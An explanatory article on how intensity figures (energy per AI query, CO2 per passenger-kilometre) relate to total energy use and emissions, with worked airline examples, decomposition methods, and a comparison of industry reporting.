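# Energy per query and total energy use: AI disclosure compared with airline emissions reporting

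## Activity, intensity and total: the arithmetic behind the two kinds of figure

Companies and whole industries report their energy use and greenhouse-gas emissions in two ways. They can publish a total, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) an airline released last year, or a ratio, such as the grams it released per passenger per kilometre. The ratio can fall while the total rises. Figures in Our World in Data's *What share of global CO₂ emissions come from aviation* (2024) show that global aviation's CO2 per passenger-kilometre more than halved between 1990 and 2019, while its total emissions roughly doubled. Developers of artificial intelligence have begun to publish ratios too. *Inference Water and Energy Use* (Chun, Donnelly and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) puts the electricity behind a median request to the chatbot ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex at 0.33 watt-hours.

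Activity is the amount of service that a company delivers in a period: passenger-kilometres flown, for instance, or queries answered. Intensity is energy or emissions divided by activity. The total, which many reports call the absolute figure, is all the energy the company uses, or all the emissions it releases, in the period. Every such figure has a boundary, meaning the list of what it counts. One data-centre operator may count the electricity for cooling and for idle servers where another leaves both out. The three quantities fit together in one equation:

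total = activity × intensity

The equation is true by definition, because intensity is the total divided by activity. Errors come from putting mismatched figures into it.

### The units

Airlines measure passenger traffic in revenue passenger-kilometres (RPK). One RPK is one paying passenger carried one kilometre, and one available seat-kilometre (ASK) is one seat offered for sale over one kilometre, whether or not anyone sits in it. IATA's *Understanding Air Traffic Metrics* (2024), a guide from the airlines' trade association, uses RPK to measure demand and ASK to measure supply. RPK divided by ASK is the load factor, the share of seats that airlines fill. A 180-seat aircraft that flies 1,000 kilometres with 150 paying passengers produces 150,000 RPK and 180,000 ASK, a load factor of 83%. To count passengers and freight together, airlines convert each passenger into a standard weight and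 use the revenue tonne-kilometre (RTK), which is one tonne of paying load carried one kilometre.

For AI, the usual unit of activity is the query, which is one request to a system and the response to it. A finer unit is the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, such as "un-", "break" or "able" (Garland and Heneghan, 2026, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*). Roughly 400 words make 500 tokens. Energy per query is usually given in watt-hours (Wh). A 100-watt television uses 0.25 Wh in nine seconds. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million watt-hours.

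AI companies use energy both for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference energy grows with the number of queries, but training energy does not. Training energy can still be large. Epoch AI, a research group, compares the energy used in the final training run of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 with the energy needed to power a town of 4,000 Americans for a year.

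### Matching the boundary and the period

Any two of activity, intensity and total can be used to calculate the third, provided that all three cover the same things over the same period. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) multiplies 2.5 billion AI queries a day in July 2025 by 0.3 Wh each to get 750 MWh a day, which is a steady draw of about 31 megawatts. Because the per-query figure is for text answers, this total leaves out training energy, and the multiplication treats all 2.5 billion queries as alike.

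Companies that calculate an intensity from their own records have to take the same care. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google divided the energy their servers used by the number of prompts over the same period, which was at least a day. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Corporate Standard, a widely used rulebook for company emissions accounts, requires a company to describe its boundaries and reporting period (Exponential Roadmap Initiative, *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard*, 2026).

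Multiplying activity by intensity and comparing the product with the published total is a quick way to check whether the three figures belong together. For 2018, *The contribution of global aviation to anthropogenic climate forcing* (Lee, Fahey and colleagues, 2020) gives 8,269 billion revenue passenger-kilometres and 125 grams of CO2 per passenger-kilometre, which multiply to its total of 1,034 million tonnes. They match because the paper divides all of aviation's CO2, including freight, by passenger-kilometres alone, so 125 grams is somewhat more than a passenger's own share. For 2019, Our World in Data gives more than 8 trillion passenger-kilometres, 157 grams per passenger-kilometre and a total of around 1 billion tonnes. The first two multiply to at least 1.25 billion tonnes before any freight is counted, so the three figures cannot share one boundary, though each may be correct within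 its own.

A common mistake with AI figures is to estimate total energy by multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries. Suppose nine queries use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 2.7 Wh. The median, or middle value, is 0.2 Wh, and ten times that is 2 Wh, but the queries used 4.5 Wh. The multiplication gives the correct total only with the mean, here 0.45 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very heavy prompts pull the mean away from what a typical user does. That is a fair choice for describing a typical prompt, but the median can't be used to calculate a total because it doesn't reflect how much energy the heavy prompts use, which may be most of the total.

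Garland and Heneghan modelled a university that buys AI services and estimates the electricity behind its AI use by multiplying a typical per-query figure by the number of visible prompts. In their model, this estimate understates the true figure about 3.4-fold at present usage and about 15-fold in a 2030 scenario of heavy use. The estimate is too low because the heaviest 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity, and because one visible prompt can trigger several further calls to the model that the university never sees or counts. Garland and Heneghan had no measurements of the mix of tasks and had to assume one, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

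Training makes the boundary matter in another way. Suppose a company does include training in its per-query figure, by spreading a fixed amount of energy F over all its queries. Then

energy per query = inference energy per query + F / number of queries

If training took 100 billion Wh, it adds 1 Wh to each query once the company has served 100 billion queries, and 0.2 Wh once it has served 500 billion. The per-query figure falls because people used the service more, with no gain in efficiency, while total energy use keeps rising.

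### The break-even rule

How large must an efficiency gain be to outrun growth? Let activity grow by a fraction *a*, so that it becomes (1 + *a*) times what it was, and let intensity fall by a fraction *c*, so that it becomes (1 − *c*) times what it was. The new total is (1 + *a*)(1 − *c*) times the old one. The total falls only if that product is less than 1, which means that 1 − *c* must be less than 1/(1 + *a*), and therefore

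*c* > *a* / (1 + *a*)

For growth of 50%, *a* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. A company that grows by 50% and cuts its intensity by 20% can truthfully report the improvement, but its total still rises by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). For a tenfold rise, *a* is 9, because the increase is nine times the original amount, and the threshold is 9/10, or 90%.

| Activity grows by | Activity becomes | Cut in intensity that keeps the total level |
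|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 9% |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 33% |
| 100% | 2 times | 50% |
| 300% | 4 times | 75% |
| 900% | 10 times | 90% |

Conversely, growth of *c*/(1 − *c*) in use cancels a cut of *c* in energy per unit. Doubling cancels a 50% cut, and a tenfold rise cancels a 90% cut. Percentages make large cuts look closer together than they are. Going from a 90% cut to a 99% cut means another tenfold fall in energy per unit, so use can grow another tenfold without total energy exceeding its original level.

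### Splitting growth into parts that add up

Percentage changes in activity and intensity do not add up to the percentage change in the total. In the example above, 50% more activity and 20% less intensity gave 20% more in total, where simple addition would give 30%. Logarithms do add:

ln(total ratio) = ln(activity ratio) + ln(intensity ratio)

Each ratio is the later value divided by the earlier one. For the same company, growth contributes ln 1.5, or 0.405, and the efficiency gain contributes ln 0.8, or −0.223. They sum to 0.182, which is ln 1.2. Both parts are on the same scale, so it makes sense to say that the efficiency gain offset 55% of the increase from growth (0.223 out of 0.405). Logarithmic changes also add from year to year, so an analyst can combine annual figures into a long series.

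Splitting emissions into activity and intensity does not show whether one affects the other. Better fuel economy lowers the cost of a seat, and cheaper seats attract passengers, which economists call the rebound effect. Some of the growth in activity may therefore be due to the fall in intensity. Ritchie, in *How much does aviation contribute to climate change*, reasons that without gains in energy efficiency aviation's emissions would have quadrupled since 1990, because demand did. That follows only if demand would have grown just as fast with less efficient aircraft.

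### The mix effect

One more complication sits inside the word "intensity". Airlines fly long and short routes, and AI systems answer one-line questions and also write whole programs. The company's average intensity is a weighted sum over these kinds of use:

average intensity = *s*₁ × *I*₁ + *s*₂ × *I*₂ + …

Here *I*₁ is the intensity of the first kind of use, *s*₁ is its share of all activity, and so on. The average can therefore change because the intensities change or because the shares do. The mix effect is the part of the change due to the shares. The method paper for the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Indicators System* (2015) illustrates it with American passenger vehicles, whose average energy use per mile depended partly on how many drivers moved from cars to heavier light trucks.

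A change in the mix of queries can make a company look more efficient than it is. If a developer serves a million queries at 1 Wh each and then adds a million short automatic answers at 0.1 Wh each, average energy per query drops by 45%, from 1 Wh to 0.55 Wh, although neither kind of query has become more efficient. Total energy rises by 10%. A change in the mix can also hide real progress. *The environmental impact of ICT* cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of about 115 Wh for generating a six-second video. If one query in a hundred switched from a 0.3 Wh text answer to such a video, the average would rise almost fivefold, to about 1.45 Wh, even if both kinds of query were as efficient as before.

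In a fuller example, the number of queries doubles at the same time as each kind of query comes to use a third less energy and users shift towards tasks that use more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Light queries | 90, at 0.3 Wh each | 140, at 0.2 Wh each |
| Heavy queries | 10, at 3 Wh each | 60, at 2 Wh each |
| Average per query | 0.57 Wh | 0.74 Wh |
| Total | 57 Wh | 148 Wh |

Someone who saw only the average would conclude the service had become 30% less efficient. To separate the effects, analysts extend the logarithmic formula to three terms, one each for activity, mix and intensity. IEA (2019), a set of training slides, and the U.S. Department of Energy both divide changes in energy use this way. The activity term is the same as before. The mix term averages the logarithmic changes in each kind's share of activity, and the intensity term averages the logarithmic changes in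 each kind's intensity. Both weight each kind by its share of the energy.

Those energy shares differ between the start and the end of the period, so the analyst has to choose a value in between. With a simple midpoint, the three terms usually miss the true change by a small residual. They add up exactly if the analyst instead uses the logarithmic mean, which for two values *x* and *y* is (*y* − *x*)/ln(*y*/*x*), and rescales the weights to sum to one. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) is a practical guide to this method. In the example it yields +0.69 for activity, +0.67 for mix and −0.41 for intensity, which sum to 0.95, the logarithm of the 2.6-fold rise in the total. The shift towards heavy queries pushed energy use up nearly as much as the doubling of queries did. An outsider could not work that out from one published average, because the calculation needs activity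 and energy for each kind of use.

### What each figure is good for

A ratio is the right figure for comparing efficiency because it removes the effect of size. A reader can compare a small airline with a large one, or this year's AI model with last year's, as long as the service and the boundary are alike. These often differ. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), from researchers at Microsoft, notes that public figures for energy per query vary by more than a factor of ten.

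A total measures the burden on the grid and the climate. A grid operator has to supply the megawatt-hours however many queries they answered, and the warming from CO2 depends on how many tonnes build up in the air. Lee and colleagues count 32.6 billion tonnes from aviation between 1940 and 2018, about half from the last twenty years, when CO2 per passenger-kilometre was falling. A total is a poor guide to efficiency, though. Aviation's emissions dropped sharply in 2020 because the pandemic kept passengers at home, but the aircraft that still flew burned fuel much as they had the year before.

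## How emissions per passenger-kilometre are calculated, and what moves the number

The usual efficiency figure for an airline is grams of CO2 per revenue passenger-kilometre. For a single flight it comes from five inputs:

grams of CO2 per RPK = (fuel burned × CO2 per kg of fuel × passengers' share) ÷ (passengers × distance)

An airline's annual figure is calculated the same way, by dividing the emissions from all its flights by their total passenger-kilometres. Analysts must make choices about nearly every input, so two careful calculations for one airline can disagree. EasyJet puts its emissions at 66.6 grams per passenger-kilometre. Gössling, Klöwer and colleagues estimated 74.2 grams, 11% more, in *Large carbon dioxide emissions avoidance potential in improved commercial air transport efficiency* (2026).

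### One flight, step by step

Google's *Travel Impact Model* (2022), the method behind the emissions estimates on its flight-search site, includes a worked example for a Boeing 787-9 flight from Zurich to San Francisco. The aircraft has 257 seats, 84.5% of them full, and freight makes up 8% of the load by weight.

ICAO (2010), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, points out that airlines do not publish their fuel data for each flight, so outsiders estimate fuel use from the aircraft type and the distance. Google's tables for the 787-9 list 1,638 kg of fuel for take-off and landing. For the rest of the flight, they list 52,962 kg over 5,000 nautical miles and 58,072 kg over 5,500. This flight covers 5,180 nautical miles between the take-off and landing phases, and interpolating linearly between the two values gives 54,802 kg for that distance.

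Burning a kilogram of jet fuel releases 3.16 kg of CO2, the factor in IATA's *Passenger CO2 Calculation Methodology*. The gas weighs more than the fuel because each carbon atom picks up two oxygen atoms from the air. Google and IATA both split emissions between passengers and freight by weight, counting each passenger with baggage as 100 kg. The 217 passengers count as 21.7 tonnes and the freight weighs 1.9 tonnes, so passengers account for 92% of the emissions.

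| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned | 1,638 kg + 54,802 kg | 56,440 kg |
| CO2 released | × 3.16 | 178,350 kg |
| Passengers' share | × 92% | 164,082 kg |
| Per passenger | ÷ 217 | 756 kg |
| Per passenger-kilometre | ÷ 9,369 km | 81 g |

The result also depends on who counts as a passenger. Revenue passenger-kilometres include only paying passengers, but IATA's method also includes airline staff who travel free, which slightly lowers emissions per passenger-kilometre.

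### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input at a time. Fuel stays at 56,440 kg in every row except the last, where the flight is shorter.

| Change to the Zurich–San Francisco flight | Grams of CO2 per passenger-kilometre |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| 65% of seats full | 102 |
| 95% of seats full | 72 |
| Same floor space fitted with 411 economy seats | 52 |
| Weighted by cabin class: economy passenger | 50 |
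| Weighted by cabin class: business passenger | 201 |
| All emissions assigned to passengers | 88 |
| 10 tonnes of freight instead of 1.9 | 60 |
| Flown distance instead of the shortest path | 79 |
| Same aircraft and load on a 960 km flight | 105 |

**Load factor.** A fuller cabin spreads the fuel over more people. It also makes the aircraft heavier, which burns a little more fuel, so the table slightly overstates the gain. For an Airbus A350-1000, Gössling and colleagues calculated that fuel burn is 5.8% to 13.9% higher with 80% of seats full than with 20%, depending on distance. Scaled to this flight, their result implies that filling the cabin from 84.5% to 95% would add 1% to 2.5% to the fuel burn, giving about 74 grams instead of 72.

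**Seats per aircraft.** IATA counts a business seat on a wide-body aircraft as taking up as much room as four economy seats, and a premium-economy seat as much as one and a half. A 787-9 with 48 business, 21 premium-economy and 188 economy seats would therefore have room for 411 economy seats instead, just under its certified limit of 420. At the same load factor it would carry 130 more people. Their added weight of 13 tonnes would raise fuel burn by several per cent, so emissions would be in the mid-50s of grams per passenger-kilometre, still about a third below the original figure.

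Cabin-class weighting redistributes a flight's emissions among its passengers without changing the total or the average per passenger-kilometre. On this flight, IATA's factors of 1, 1.5 and 4 assign 50 grams per kilometre to an economy passenger, 76 to one in premium economy and 201 to one in business. ICAO's 2010 method used a ratio of 1 to 2 between economy and all premium cabins, which would give 64 and 127 grams.

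ICAO has since moved its calculator to four cabin classes. ICAO (2025) explains that the old version may have assumed too many economy seats and so underestimated the footprint of each seat. ICAO (2026) warns United Nations bodies, which use the calculator to account for their own emissions, that their total may rise significantly even if staff fly fewer kilometres, because the calculator now assigns more of the emissions to business and first-class trips. Across commercial aviation, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, attributed nearly 20% of 2019 emissions to premium passengers and 15% to freight, as GreenAir News reported.

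Freight is light on this flight, so the rule for dividing emissions between passengers and freight changes the result by only a few grams. ICAO's 2010 method adds 50 kg per seat to passenger weight to cover seats, toilets, galleys and crew, which gives 83 grams. IATA advises against the addition unless local rules require it. Gössling and colleagues describe assigning half of the freight's emissions to passengers, which gives 84 grams. An airline that divides the emissions from all its fuel by passenger-kilometres gets 88 grams.

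On a flight with 10 tonnes of freight, the method of dividing emissions between passengers and freight matters far more. Dividing emissions by weight gives 60 grams per passenger-kilometre, while assigning them all to passengers still gives 88. An airline that divides by weight can therefore lower its figure per passenger by loading more freight, although the aircraft burns slightly more fuel. The footprint of the freight also depends on how full the cabin is, according to TNO (2020), a Dutch research institute.

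**Distance.** The great-circle distance, the shortest path between two airports over the Earth's surface, is 9,369 km for this route. Google estimates that aircraft fly 2.7% further on it, or 9,625 km, and that the worldwide average is about 5%. The percentage is higher on short routes. ICAO adds 50 km to any route under 550 km, which lowers the calculated emissions per passenger-kilometre for a 500 km flight by 9%.

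The choice of distance also determines how much a detour affects the result. If an airline flies around closed airspace, fuel use and flown distance rise together, so grams per flown passenger-kilometre hardly change, but grams per great-circle passenger-kilometre rise because the great-circle distance between the two cities stays the same.

**Stage length.** The stage length is the distance of a single flight. Take-off and climb use a lot of fuel, and a short flight has few kilometres to spread it over. Google's fuel tables imply 105 grams per flown kilometre for this 787-9 and load over 960 km, 89 grams over 1,880 km and 79 grams over 9,290 km. Gössling and colleagues fitted a formula to their whole set of flights:

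grams per RPK ≈ 54 / (load factor + 0.01) + 35,000 / (distance in km + 180)

The formula gives 57 grams per passenger-kilometre for a full aircraft flying 10,000 km. Halving the load factor raises that to 109 grams, and cutting the distance to 1,000 km with every seat full raises it to 83 grams. Individual flights vary widely around the formula's estimates, partly because aircraft models differ. Short flights emit more per passenger-kilometre, so an airline can lower its average just by dropping short routes (the mix effect).

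### Four denominators

Airlines can also divide emissions by revenue tonne-kilometres, available seat-kilometres or available tonne-kilometres. An available tonne-kilometre (ATK) is capacity for one tonne of load, used or not, flown one kilometre. The table applies all four measures to the same flight at three load factors, again with fuel fixed and 1.9 tonnes of freight. It assumes the aircraft could carry 40 tonnes on this route.

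| Grams of CO2 per | 65% full | 84.5% full | 95% full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue passenger-kilometre | 102 | 81 | 72 |
| Revenue tonne-kilometre | 1,024 | 807 | 724 |
| Available seat-kilometre | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| Available tonne-kilometre | 476 | 476 | 476 |
| **Flight total (tonnes of CO2)** | **178** | **178** | **178** |

Both revenue measures improve as the aircraft fills, and the RTK figure is always ten times the RPK figure because ten passengers count as one tonne. RTK suits an airline with a large freight business because it doesn't require splitting emissions between passengers and freight. The measures based on available capacity describe the aircraft and its layout, regardless of how much the airline sells. They are useful for comparing aircraft but make a half-empty flight look as efficient as a full one. The ASK figure even rises slightly as seats fill, because passengers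 then take a larger share of the emissions from the freight.

### What the usual figure leaves out

Producing and transporting jet fuel also releases greenhouse gases. Google counts 3.84 kg of CO2 equivalent (CO2e) per kilogram of fuel, of which 3.19 kg comes from burning the fuel and 0.65 kg from producing it. CO2e converts other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. With Google's figure, the Zurich flight comes to 98 grams per passenger-kilometre instead of 81. IATA's standard method leaves out fuel production, but airlines may include it if they say so.

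Aircraft also warm the climate through effects other than CO2. Contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air, trap heat when they persist. Google's *How emissions are estimated* attributes about a third of aviation's total warming to them. Engines also emit nitrogen oxides, which change atmospheric chemistry and cause net warming.

The British government suggests multiplying CO2 by 1.7 to account for these effects (Allekotte, Kräck and Kämper, 2026, *Harmonized GHG Emission Factors for Air Travel in Germany*). That would raise the Zurich flight from 81 to 137 grams. ICAO applies no multiplier because, in its view, scientists have not agreed on one. A single multiplier also gives only a rough estimate for an individual flight, because a small number of flights cause most contrail warming.

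Including these effects can change which flights look best. Allekotte and colleagues, who count fuel production and non-CO2 warming, give averages of 195 grams of CO2e per passenger-kilometre for flights of 500 to 1,500 km, 156 for 1,500 to 4,000 km and 207 for longer ones. Long flights look efficient on CO2 alone but have the highest average here, probably in part because of their roomier cabins and the hours they spend at altitudes where contrails form. The other effects do not necessarily shrink along with CO2 per passenger-kilometre. In Europe, CO2 per passenger-kilometre fell from 89 grams in 2019 to 83 in 2023, but nitrogen oxide emissions have grown faster than CO2 emissions since 2009, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) page *Environmental efficiency*.

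Net accounting can lower the figure further. An airline may subtract offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere, or count the savings from sustainable aviation fuel. This fuel, made from sources such as waste oils or plants, releases about as much CO2 in flight as ordinary jet fuel, but much of that carbon comes from material that absorbed it recently. If an airline bought offsets for half the emissions of the Zurich flight and subtracted them, it could report 40 grams without burning less fuel.

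IATA forbids that subtraction in its per-passenger method. Until a worldwide system for trading sustainable fuel claims exists, it lets an airline count sustainable fuel that the airline itself paid for, but only on routes from the airport where it used the fuel. Annual reports are less uniform. Gössling and colleagues found that some airlines deduct savings from sustainable fuel, some leave out passenger-kilometres and some combine the fuel for freight and passengers, which made the researchers' estimates hard to check against company figures.

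### How far efficiency could lower the number

Stefan Gössling of Linnaeus University and Milan Klöwer of Oxford led the study behind those estimates. They modelled the fuel burn of each combination of route, airline and aircraft from its distance, cabin layout and load, using data from ICAO, IATA and the company AirlineData. The study covers 27.5 million flights in 2023 between 26,156 pairs of cities. These flights carried 3.55 billion passengers and released 578 million tonnes of CO2, an average of 84.4 grams per passenger-kilometre. The data include about 83% of the passenger-kilometres that ICAO counts for the year.

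Routes ranged from 32 grams, between Milan and Seoul, to 888 grams, between two airports in Papua New Guinea. Among airlines, LATAM's Chilean operation averaged 69 grams and Air Algérie averaged 115. The extremes are less certain than the average. The researchers had no airline-specific load factor for about a fifth of flights, so they used a worldwide average, and they expect the largest errors in small and remote places.

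Airlines could cut emissions with aircraft and layouts already in use. More than one airline or aircraft type served 13,666 city pairs, and if every flight on each pair matched the most efficient combination there, emissions would fall by an estimated 10.7%, from 578 to 517 million tonnes. The University of Oxford's *Global aviation emissions could be halved through maximising efficiency gains* describes this saving as achievable immediately. However, the calculation improves every route at once and doesn't check whether airlines own enough of the efficient aircraft to do this, since moving a 787-9 to one route takes it off another.

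The theoretical saving of 50% or more comes from three steps. Airlines would replace their whole fleets with the most efficient models, which saves 25% to 28%, or up to 34% if every aircraft were a 787-9. They would also remove premium cabins to fit 26% to 57% more seats, and raise load factors from 79% to 95%. Gössling and colleagues calculate a total saving of 55% to 76%, but they treat 57% more seats as a 57% cut in fuel per seat. Spreading the same fuel over 57% more seats cuts fuel per seat by 36%, and 26% more seats cuts it by 21%. With that correction, the three steps save about 52% to 65%, not counting the extra fuel that heavier aircraft would burn.

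Halving emissions per passenger-kilometre is therefore still possible on paper, but cutting them by three-quarters is not. Even halving them may be optimistic, because the seat figures come from long-haul A350s and 787s, and short-haul aircraft have fewer premium seats to remove.

These savings assume that the same number of passengers fly the same distances. By the break-even rule, traffic growth of 12% would cancel the 10.7% saving. Denser cabins and higher load factors save fuel only if airlines operate fewer flights. In Oxford's announcement, Klöwer says that efficiency policies could cut emissions by more than half without reducing flight numbers. But if airlines kept all their flights and sold the extra seats to new passengers, grams per passenger-kilometre would fall by half or more, while total emissions would fall only by the quarter or so that comes from better aircraft.

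The researchers also modelled a limit on each flight's emissions intensity that varies with its distance and load factor. A limit set at the current average would cut emissions by 8.6%, and a limit a third lower would cut them by 34.6%. These savings, too, hold only if traffic does not grow.

### What travellers see

Four widely used methods turn these choices into a number for a traveller. The most formal is the European Union's Flight Emissions Label, which EASA issues under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3170* (2024). The regulation is in force, and the Commission planned for the label to be fully operational from July 2025 (European Commission, *EU introduces Flight Emissions Label for more informed and sustainable travelling*, 2024). Airlines do not have to join, but those that do must label all their flights to or from EU airports (EASA, *Definitions for Flight Emissions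 Label*). EASA bases each label on the airline's independently verified fuel data from the same season a year earlier. The label covers fuel production and any sustainable fuel that the airline loaded at the departure airport, but not nitrogen oxides.

The 2026 version of ICAO's calculator covers four cabin classes and freight. IATA's method is a recommendation to its member airlines, and Google's Travel Impact Model uses the same cabin factors. Since July 2025, Google Flights has shown the EU label's estimates where they exist and used the Travel Impact Model elsewhere. To keep the two comparable, Google leaves sustainable fuel out of the main figure and shows the saving separately. It also places each flight in one of three classes, based on how much warming contrails add to the warming from fuel: up to 20%, 20% to 100%, or over 100%.

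| | EU label | ICAO calculator | IATA method | Google Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions included | Fuel production and burning | CO2 from burning | CO2 from burning, production optional | Fuel production and burning |
| Source of fuel data | Airline's verified records | Model | Airline's records where possible | EU label or model |
| Kilograms per passenger for the trip | Yes, shown first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
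| Grams per passenger-kilometre | Yes, after a click | No | No | No |

An economy passenger on the Zurich flight would see 472 kg of CO2 under IATA's rules and 573 kg of CO2e under Google's, mostly because Google includes fuel production. Only the EU label gives emissions both per trip and per kilometre. It shows the trip figure first, beside a percentage comparing it with a benchmark for the route, and shows the per-kilometre figure when the customer clicks or hovers.

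The order suits travellers, because the ratio alone can mislead them about a journey's emissions. In the data of Gössling and colleagues, Milan to Seoul has the lowest emissions per passenger-kilometre and the Papua New Guinea route has the highest. But the flight to Seoul is nearly thirty times as long, so each passenger accounts for roughly 280 kg of CO2 on either route. None of the four methods gives the airline's annual emissions.

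## Airline intensity and airline totals side by side

Scientists and industry bodies estimate aviation's total annual emissions, and their estimates go back far enough that totals and intensity can be compared over sixty years.

### From 1960 to 2018

Lee and colleagues put passenger traffic at 109 billion revenue passenger-kilometres in 1960 and 8,269 billion in 2018, a 76-fold rise. Over the same years, CO2 emissions grew 6.8-fold, to 1,034 million tonnes. CO2 per passenger-kilometre therefore fell about elevenfold, from roughly 1,400 grams to 125. Lee and colleagues describe the gain as approximately eightfold. The load factor also rose from about 60% to 82%, so CO2 per available seat-kilometre fell by a factor of 8.2, and the eightfold figure may refer to seats rather than passengers.

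Over nearly six decades, traffic grew an average of 7.7% a year, intensity fell 4.1% a year and emissions grew a little over 3% a year. The fall in intensity was impressive engineering, but by the break-even rule, intensity would have had to fall 7.2% a year to keep emissions level.

Aviation emissions rose fastest in the 1960s, at 8% a year, and then by 1% to 3% a year in each of the next four decades. Between 2013 and 2018 the rate rose to 5%. Lee and colleagues calculate that annual emissions grew by 44 million tonnes a year over that period, about three times the average increase since 1960.

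### Route by route, 2013 to 2019

Graver, Rutherford and Zheng (2020), unlike Lee and colleagues, separated passenger emissions from freight emissions in their ICCT inventory, *CO2 Emissions from Commercial Aviation*. They used flight schedules to model the fuel burned by each combination of route, airline and aircraft, split it between passengers and freight by weight, and adjusted the results upwards because such models tend to underestimate real fuel use. Their 2019 total of 920 million tonnes of CO2 was within 1% of IATA's.

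Between 2013 and 2019 passenger traffic grew 50%, from 5,804 to 8,709 billion passenger-kilometres. Passengers' CO2 grew 33%, from 592 to 785 million tonnes. Intensity fell 12%, from 102 to 90 grams. In logarithms:

ln(785/592) = ln(8,709/5,804) + ln(intensity ratio)

0.282 = 0.406 − 0.124

The efficiency gain therefore offset 30% of the increase from growth. To keep emissions level, airlines would have needed a 33% cut in intensity.

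The inventory also counts available seats, so the efficiency term can be split further. The load factor rose from 79.8% to 82.8%, which contributes −0.037, and the fall in CO2 per available seat-kilometre contributes −0.087. Airlines cannot keep raising the load factor for long. Filling every seat left empty in 2019 would offset less than three years of traffic growth at the 2013–2019 rate.

Graver and colleagues divide the world into 21 groups of routes. Intensity fell in all 21, and emissions rose in all 21.

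| Route group | CO2 per passenger-kilometre, 2013–2019 | Passenger CO2, 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Within Asia/Pacific | −11% | +50% |
| Within North America | −11% | +16% |
| Within Europe | −13% | +35% |
| Europe–Middle East | −7% | +61% |
| Africa–Asia/Pacific | −18% | +2% |

Airlines flying within Asia/Pacific and within North America improved their efficiency by the same percentage, but emissions grew three times as fast in Asia/Pacific because traffic there grew by more than two-thirds. Comparing only the changes in intensity would not show this difference.

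### IATA's paired report

IATA has collected emissions data directly from airlines since 2024 and publishes totals and ratios in one table. The *Net Zero Progress Report 2024* uses data from 82 operators, which carry 45% of IATA members' traffic, along with other internal IATA data. Gross emissions are the emissions from the engines, and net emissions are gross emissions minus carbon offsets and the savings that airlines attribute to sustainable aviation fuel.

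| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross CO2 (million tonnes) | 914 | 495 | 597 | 733 | 882 | 942 |
| Net CO2 (million tonnes) | 912 | 476 | 562 | 711 | 874 | 933 |
| Net grams per revenue tonne-kilometre | 845 | 931 | 912 | 869 | 856 | 824 |
| Net grams per available tonne-kilometre | 592 | 557 | 564 | 585 | 587 | 578 |

In 2024, according to IATA's *2024 Aviation Emissions* (2025), traffic grew 10.8%, net emissions per revenue tonne-kilometre fell 3.7%, and net emissions grew 6.7%. IATA attributes the fall in intensity mainly to fuller aircraft. The table shows that emissions per available tonne-kilometre, which do not depend on how full the aircraft are, fell only 1.6%, so fuller aircraft account for about 60% of the improvement. IATA attributes the slow progress on the rest to late deliveries of new aircraft, which force airlines to keep flying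 older ones.

The pandemic reversed the usual pattern of rising emissions and falling intensity. In 2020, net emissions almost halved to the lowest level in the table, while emissions per revenue tonne-kilometre rose 10% to the highest level because aircraft carried so little.

Subtracting offsets from emissions also affects the intensity ratios. IATA's figures show intensity falling from 931 grams in 2020 to 912 in 2021, but airlines used 35.2 million tonnes of offsets in 2021, nearly twice as many as the year before. Calculated from gross emissions, intensity was about 968 grams in both years, so the whole improvement came from offsets.

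IATA explains in the report why it publishes both figures. It argues that net zero is a target for total emissions, but that intensity shows airlines' progress even when traffic growth exceeds the effect of their measures. This is a good argument for 2024, when efficiency improved although emissions rose 6.7%. But in such years intensity alone gives the wrong impression of emissions, which is a reason to publish it next to the total, as IATA does.

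The next table shows the periods together. The last column is calculated with the logarithmic method. Traffic is in passenger-kilometres in the first two rows. In the other two, traffic is in tonne-kilometres and emissions are net.

| Period and source | Traffic | Intensity | Total CO2 | Share of growth offset by efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–2018, Lee and colleagues | 76-fold | −91% | 6.8-fold | 56% |
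| 2013–2019, Graver and colleagues | +50% | −12% | +33% | 30% |
| 2019–2024, IATA | +5% | −2.5% | +2.3% | 53% |
| 2023–2024, IATA | +10.8% | −3.7% | +6.7% | 37% |

The consultancy IBA put 2025 emissions at 960 million tonnes, 2.7% above 2019, according to AIN's *IBA shows carbon intensity dip emissions still rising* (2026). IBA's figure for 2024 was 925 million tonnes, so emissions rose by nearly 4% in 2025. Passenger traffic grew 5.7% that year, according to IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026). GreenAir News had estimated a higher 2025 total, around 985 million tonnes, from IATA's forecast of fuel use.

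IBA also reports that intensity fell 20%, from 860 grams per revenue tonne-kilometre in 2018 to 690 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with IATA's series. Dividing 960 million tonnes by 690 grams gives about 1,390 billion tonne-kilometres, 23% more than IATA's figures imply for 2024. Traffic did not grow that much in one year, so IBA and IATA must be counting traffic or emissions differently. The total is above its 2019 level in each source, but the 20% fall can't be treated as a continuation of IATA's series.

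Cleaner fuel has done little to close the gap. IATA expects sustainable fuel to make up 0.8% of aviation fuel in 2026 (*SAF Production Volumes Still Disappointing*, 2026).

### Goals for efficiency and goals for the total

The industry and the governments that regulate it have set goals of both kinds.

| Goal | Set by | What it measures | Can traffic growth break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency 1.5% better each year, 2009–2020 | IATA | Intensity | No |
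| Fuel efficiency 2% better each year | ICAO | Intensity | No |
| Carbon-neutral growth from 2020 | IATA and ICAO | Net total | Yes, unless airlines buy enough offsets |
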